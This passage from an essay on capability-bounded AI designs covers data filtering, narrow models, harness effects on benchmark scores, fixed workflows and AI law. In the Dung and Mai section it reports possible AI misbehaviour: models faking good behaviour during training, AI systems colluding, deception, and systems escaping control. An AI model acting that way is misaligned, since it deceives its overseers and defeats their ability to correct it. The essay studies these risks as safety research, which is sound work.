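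Filtering also seems to work poorly on general tendencies. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without special knowledge.

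Filtering can therefore support only a narrow bound. Without outside material, a model can't recall an arbitrary fact if the developer removed every mention of it and nothing in the remaining text implies it. To extend this bound to a skill, such as making a particular pathogen, someone would have to show that the skill depends on such facts.

### Models for one field

A developer can train a model on only one subject instead of removing one subject from a general model. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, takes in a protein's chemical sequence and outputs the positions of its atoms. It may be better at this than any person, but it can't write an email or plan a robbery. As with the pocket calculator, this limit is visible in the design, which has no way to take in such a request or express the result.

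In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger of AGI comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. On this view, developers can avoid the most dangerous systems by leaving out any one of the three.

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 took up this scheme in a consensus document on research priorities. It gives three examples:

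| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence in its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | low | low | high |
| Robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| Future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | high | low | high |

The contributors consider the first two easy to control. They expect the risk of losing control of the car to be negligible, because it can only drive.

The scheme is more useful for preventing loss of control than for preventing misuse. A model that designs toxic molecules could have no autonomy and no ability outside chemistry, but a person who wants to poison someone could supply the autonomy and the other skills. In some fields, high intelligence alone is enough to make a system dangerous.

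The three properties also differ in how easily someone can add them. Autonomy is often the easiest. AutoGPT, for example, turned GPT-4 into a simple agent, whereas making AlphaFold general would require training a different model. In a single system, a lack of generality is therefore harder to remove than a lack of autonomy, but a collection of narrow systems can be general as a whole, as in Drexler's proposal.

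A model is narrow in this sense only if its training was narrow. Fine-tuning a general model for one field can leave its other abilities in place, as it did with Centaur. Even a model trained from scratch on legal documents alone would learn something about medicine, murder, engineering and finance, because the documents discuss them.

Small models can do very well on narrow tasks. Rathi and Radford used two networks with 61 million parameters each to build a classifier that marks medical words. It scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an existing general-purpose language model with 395 million parameters scored 0.81. Most of the advantage came from a different network design and training method. Specialised training data contributed little, since the score hardly changed when they switched to a mixture that was half medical papers.

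### The assessment from Singapore

The Singapore document had more than 100 contributors, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes and universities in 13 countries. They treat limiting any of Aguirre's three properties as a way to avoid hazardous capabilities. Isolating an agent from the systems it could damage limits autonomy, unlearning limits generality, and choosing a model no more capable than the task requires limits intelligence. They conclude that such methods are not always reliable or competitive with unrestricted systems in practice.

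The contributors regard careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after its release. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. By common benchmarks, these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. But the contributors note that filtering experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of capability filtering can remove. They recommend that developers share filters for material such as weapons instructions, since no developer benefits from having it in the training data.

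They view unlearning less favourably. It can make models safer, though it also removes some legitimate uses. Even the best methods designed to make it last have withstood only several hundred steps of further training. Unlearning also barely limits generality, because a model that has lost its knowledge of virology can still program, plan and persuade.

Developers can use the models they already have to follow the recommendation to match a model's intelligence to its task. Many people use chat systems to look up facts or summarise a text, which a much weaker model can often do. A weaker general model has no proven upper limit on its capabilities either, but if it has been in use for years, people know more about what it can be used to do.

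## What bounded designs cost, whether they combine, and who would adopt them

Choosing a weaker model for a simple job saves money, so nobody needs a safety reason to do it. Most bounded designs, however, require developers to give something up. For example, agents trained with MONA earn less measured reward, and Conjecture conceded that CoEms would be a slower path to general AI. If these losses are large, most developers will build unbounded systems, and a company that builds a safe system does little to protect people from the dangerous ones that others build.

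### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument that hand-built structure loses. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power win in the long run, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed try to improve a system by building in human knowledge, which can help for the length of a project. Soon afterwards they have far more computing power, and a general method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one.

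Both sides of the argument cite Deep Blue. Conjecture contrasted the specialised human work that went into it with AlphaZero, which was stronger and in some ways simpler. Sutton counts Deep Blue's 1997 victory as a win for computation, because massive search beat the approach of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. The two descriptions are compatible, and in both, the system that left more to computation did better. Deep Blue contained more hand-written knowledge than AlphaZero, but it relied more on search than the programs those researchers preferred.

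This is a serious problem for Conjecture's plan to have experts turn their methods into readable programs, but a smaller one for designs that can use more computing power without more hand-written knowledge. Filtering the training data, for example, adds little to the cost of training and leaves the training method unchanged. LawZero expects its predictor to become both more accurate and safer with more computation, though nobody has tested that at scale.

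### Why users may prefer agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues on economic and technical grounds that systems limited to answering questions will lose to systems that act.

The economic reason to remove people from a process is that they are slow. Suppose a bank's software takes nine minutes to assess a loan and an employee takes one minute to approve the decision. Removing the employee would save only 10% of the time. If better software assesses the loan in six seconds, the employee accounts for 91% of the total, and removing them makes the process 11 times as fast. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves.

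People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their opponents made human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move. This is a problem for Drexler's hope that people will keep the important decisions by choosing among plans, because they can still formally have the choice when they are no longer able to choose well.

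The technical reason is that acting helps a system think. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which tools to use. For instance, a medical trial that stops as soon as the evidence is clear can need far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Gwern adds a proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best question-answering system, because an agent can always choose just to answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also compares ideal systems, so it doesn't establish which kind a company can train more cheaply or safely.

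One reply is that predictors and agents have different jobs. Large models get most of their intelligence from predicting existing text, and developers can build agents around them. That is a good reason to expect predictors to remain valuable, but not to expect people to use them only as predictors. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the simpler point that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them.

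### Two scores for one model

A result from September 2026 might seem to favour structure over scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model did in unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

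| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the games it solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar result with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings retain reasoning and compress the conversation.

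The surrounding software affects scores, so anyone comparing models has to hold it constant. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's score of 99.9%, which used the Provider Adapter, to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which used the Standard harness. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) argues more generally that the usual "model score" for an agent is a score for the model and harness together.

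But the result is not evidence that bounded systems can compete, because both columns come from the same frontier model, and the better harness removes an obstacle instead of adding a limit. That harness, the Provider Adapter, also makes the system harder to inspect because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. With the Standard harness, Astra had to write down any information it would need later, and people could study the compact shorthand it used.

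Results from small models on the same benchmark offer some support for Sutton. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the best open-source entries up to the end of June. The winning team used a model with 27 billion parameters that wrote and ran its own Python code. The team reported that hand-crafted tools made it perform worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from letting it see images as well as text. The third-placed entry could propose several actions and choose between them, but its best run had all of that switched off. These competition reports are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

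### Where fixed workflows win

Structure does better when people know in advance how to do the job. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared three ways of using one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on a range of tasks. In a fixed workflow, a program written by the researchers decides which steps to take and when to call the model. An agent has the same tools but plans its own steps. The third method is a single call without tools. Four of the tasks show how much the results varied:

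| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 75%, $0.12 | 32%, $0.95 | 62%, $0.14 |
| Medical records tasks (MedAgentBench) | 87%, $0.64 | 69%, $0.65 | 0%, $0.22 |
| Working out dates | 84%, $0.28 | 93%, $0.99 | 52%, $0.10 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 63%, $0.21 | 72%, $0.54 | 93%, $0.05 |

The percentages are scores, and the costs are for 100 questions. Fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate than agents, but the agent did better on the date questions, and on the penguin questions both kinds of added structure made the results worse. The comparison leaves out the cost of labour; the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning the systems. When Kumar and colleagues had software design the workflows and their components, the results were generally better than with the hand-built versions.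 That fits Sutton's lesson, but some of the improved workflows were still ordinary Python programs. Conjecture may therefore be able to put ability into readable code without having people write it.

Businesses have commercial reasons to want such programs. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method that turns records of an agent's work into fixed procedures, much like the "reify" command that Conjecture planned for CTAC. By its estimates, a job run by agents uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a mixed procedure uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a finished program uses none, because it no longer calls a language model. The finished program also behaves the same way every time. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) recommends fixed stages for assigning customs codes to goods, because results vary less and mistakes are easier to trace.

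Companies can get part of the benefit just by giving an agent less freedom. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested an agent on a financial assistant's work. More prescriptive instructions generally made it more accurate, with little change in cost. The agent struggled mainly with practical steps, such as finding the right files and delivering the output.

A finished program that never calls a language model can have a real capability bound, because someone can read what it does. But it can only do a job that a person or an agent has already worked out. A company that saves money by using such programs still has a reason to keep a general agent for everything else.

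### Small models as helpers

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that much of an agent's work consists of narrow subtasks that a small model can be fine-tuned to do. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that proponents of this view estimated that small models could take over 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. They also estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion.

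Many users would pay slightly more per task to keep a large model rather than replace it entirely. In an experiment on 40 tasks, *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that one agent's success rate rose by 26.7 percentage points when a large model replaced a small one, for less than 3 cents more per task.

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) measured both arrangements. A frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, delegated easy parts of long programming tasks to a small model on a local computer, but still planned the work and produced the final answer.

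| System | Tasks solved, of 50 | Cost of the frontier model per task |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | 29 | $2.11 |
| With a 27-billion-parameter helper | 29 | $0.70 |
| With a 2-billion-parameter helper | 30 | $0.71 |

On 30 of the same tasks, the larger helper solved only five by itself and the smaller one solved none. The savings also depended on careful instructions. Without a short explanation of what to delegate, the frontier model paired with the smaller helper solved only 22 tasks. The median time also rose from 25 minutes for the frontier model alone to 38 minutes with the larger helper.

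Specialised small models are therefore likely to spread because they cost less. But they don't bound the system in this arrangement, because it can still do whatever the frontier model in charge can do. If a developer left out the frontier model to get a tighter limit, the system would usually fail on these tasks.

### Can the designs back one another up?

Each design has weaknesses, so developers might combine several. But combined safeguards, like Drexler's independent checks, add little protection if they all fail in the same circumstances.

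Dung and Mai examined how far alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged whether each technique would still work under each condition. The conditions were:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost, which they call a safety tax.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities advance in sudden jumps.
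- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Their summary gives these totals:

| Technique | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
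|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 5 | 0 |
| Feedback from an AI that follows written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate between two models before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Changing internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification, in which a person divides tasks among weaker AIs and a model learns from the result | 2 | 0 |
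| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 |

The first three techniques are easy to add to the standard training recipe but have almost all the same weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. Dangerous generalisation from safety training threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which is Dung and Mai's one example of safety by design. They think Scientist AI avoids deception because a system without agency has no reason to deceive, and it does not depend on people judging work they can't understand. Its main weakness is the safety tax, since they expect it to be much less capable than standard models for the foreseeable future.

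The totals are a rough guide, because one likely failure can matter more than five unlikely ones. The paper's text and summary table are also not entirely consistent. The text describes very high capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, but the table leaves the question open. The text also says deception and collusion could occur under iterated amplification, but the table lists neither as a problem for it. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory.

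Several bounded designs seem to complement each other technically. Filtering training data can remove a dangerous fact that a guardrail might fail to flag, while the guardrail can block a harmful request that needs no special knowledge. But the safety tax affects many of the designs at once. Suppose a company uses three safeguards that each have an independent 10% chance of failing, so that all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If there is also a 5% chance that managers remove all three to keep up with a competitor, the total risk rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%, and adding a fourth safeguard would barely change that figure.

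Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be able to accept the tax because they face less commercial pressure. Such a project could produce a working Scientist AI, but other developers could still ignore it.

### Keeping the limit in place

Even if a design has no flaws, its bound can fail if the system's owner gains by removing it. Leahy expected that someone could make a CoEm far more capable just by changing variables. Gu and Lin built their system so that users can freely swap either model, which is convenient and doesn't undermine a safety bound because they don't claim one. In a system meant to contain only small models, the same feature would let the owner install a frontier model soon after an inspection.

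A rival can build an ordinary unbounded system without having to remove the limits from a bounded one, so a promise by one careful company can't set a limit for everyone. Enforcement would have to cover new models and changes to existing ones. Inspectors may be able to detect a very large training run because it needs a lot of hardware. They would find it harder to notice someone running an existing model in a loop, as AutoGPT does, because that requires no new training.

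ControlAI, the nonprofit that Leahy joined when Conjecture closed, proposed a legal answer in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI for 20 years. Governments would prohibit deliberate work on superintelligence, systems that can break out of their environment, and the use of AI to improve AI at machine speed. Developers could deploy other systems only with a sound safety justification. A licensing system would limit how generally intelligent AI could become, temporarily using computing power as a proxy for ability. An international agreement would extend the rules to other countries.

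These rules would make bounded designs much more competitive by keeping their strongest rivals off the market. Leahy and Alfour's roadmap assumed that society would make some such choice. The licensing would still face the measurement problem, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do. For example, the same model can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on its harness.

### The case for aligning standard models

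The reader of the roadmap who feared that other companies would build AGI first had not seen a plan for a pause that addressed how hard it would be to enforce internationally or what would happen if Russia and China continued. This reader thought the realistic course was to make agents built from ordinary language models follow instructions well enough, even if their written reasoning is imperfect.

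The reader also doubted that alignment has to be nearly perfect. People can have cruel thoughts without acting on them, and an agent that reflects on its own behaviour might likewise bring its conflicting tendencies into line with its main aim. If so, an agent mostly inclined to follow instructions might be safe enough. The reader admitted that nobody knows yet whether this would work.

Leahy replied that people who argue this way start from the AI that companies are likely to build and then hope it can be made safe. He preferred to ask what plan would produce a safe system. His objection is fair, but a plan that depends on international enforcement also needs a reason to expect that enforcement. Aligning standard models has the advantage that companies already pay for it, since training with human feedback makes a product more useful as well as better behaved. But the techniques companies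 use most readily tend to fail together, by Dung and Mai's assessment.

### What the law limits

The main laws on advanced AI regulate what developers do about risk and how people use their systems. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses, such as social scoring. Companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train have extra duties under the Act to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. China requires providers of public generative AI services to follow content rules and, in many cases, undergo a security assessment.

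None of these laws sets a general ceiling on ability or requires a design that bounds capability. The closest is probably the European Commission's power to make a company restrict or withdraw a particular general-purpose model. That could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but the Commission would have to act case by case. Under the AI Act, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs brings additional duties, and a company that fulfils them can train a larger one.
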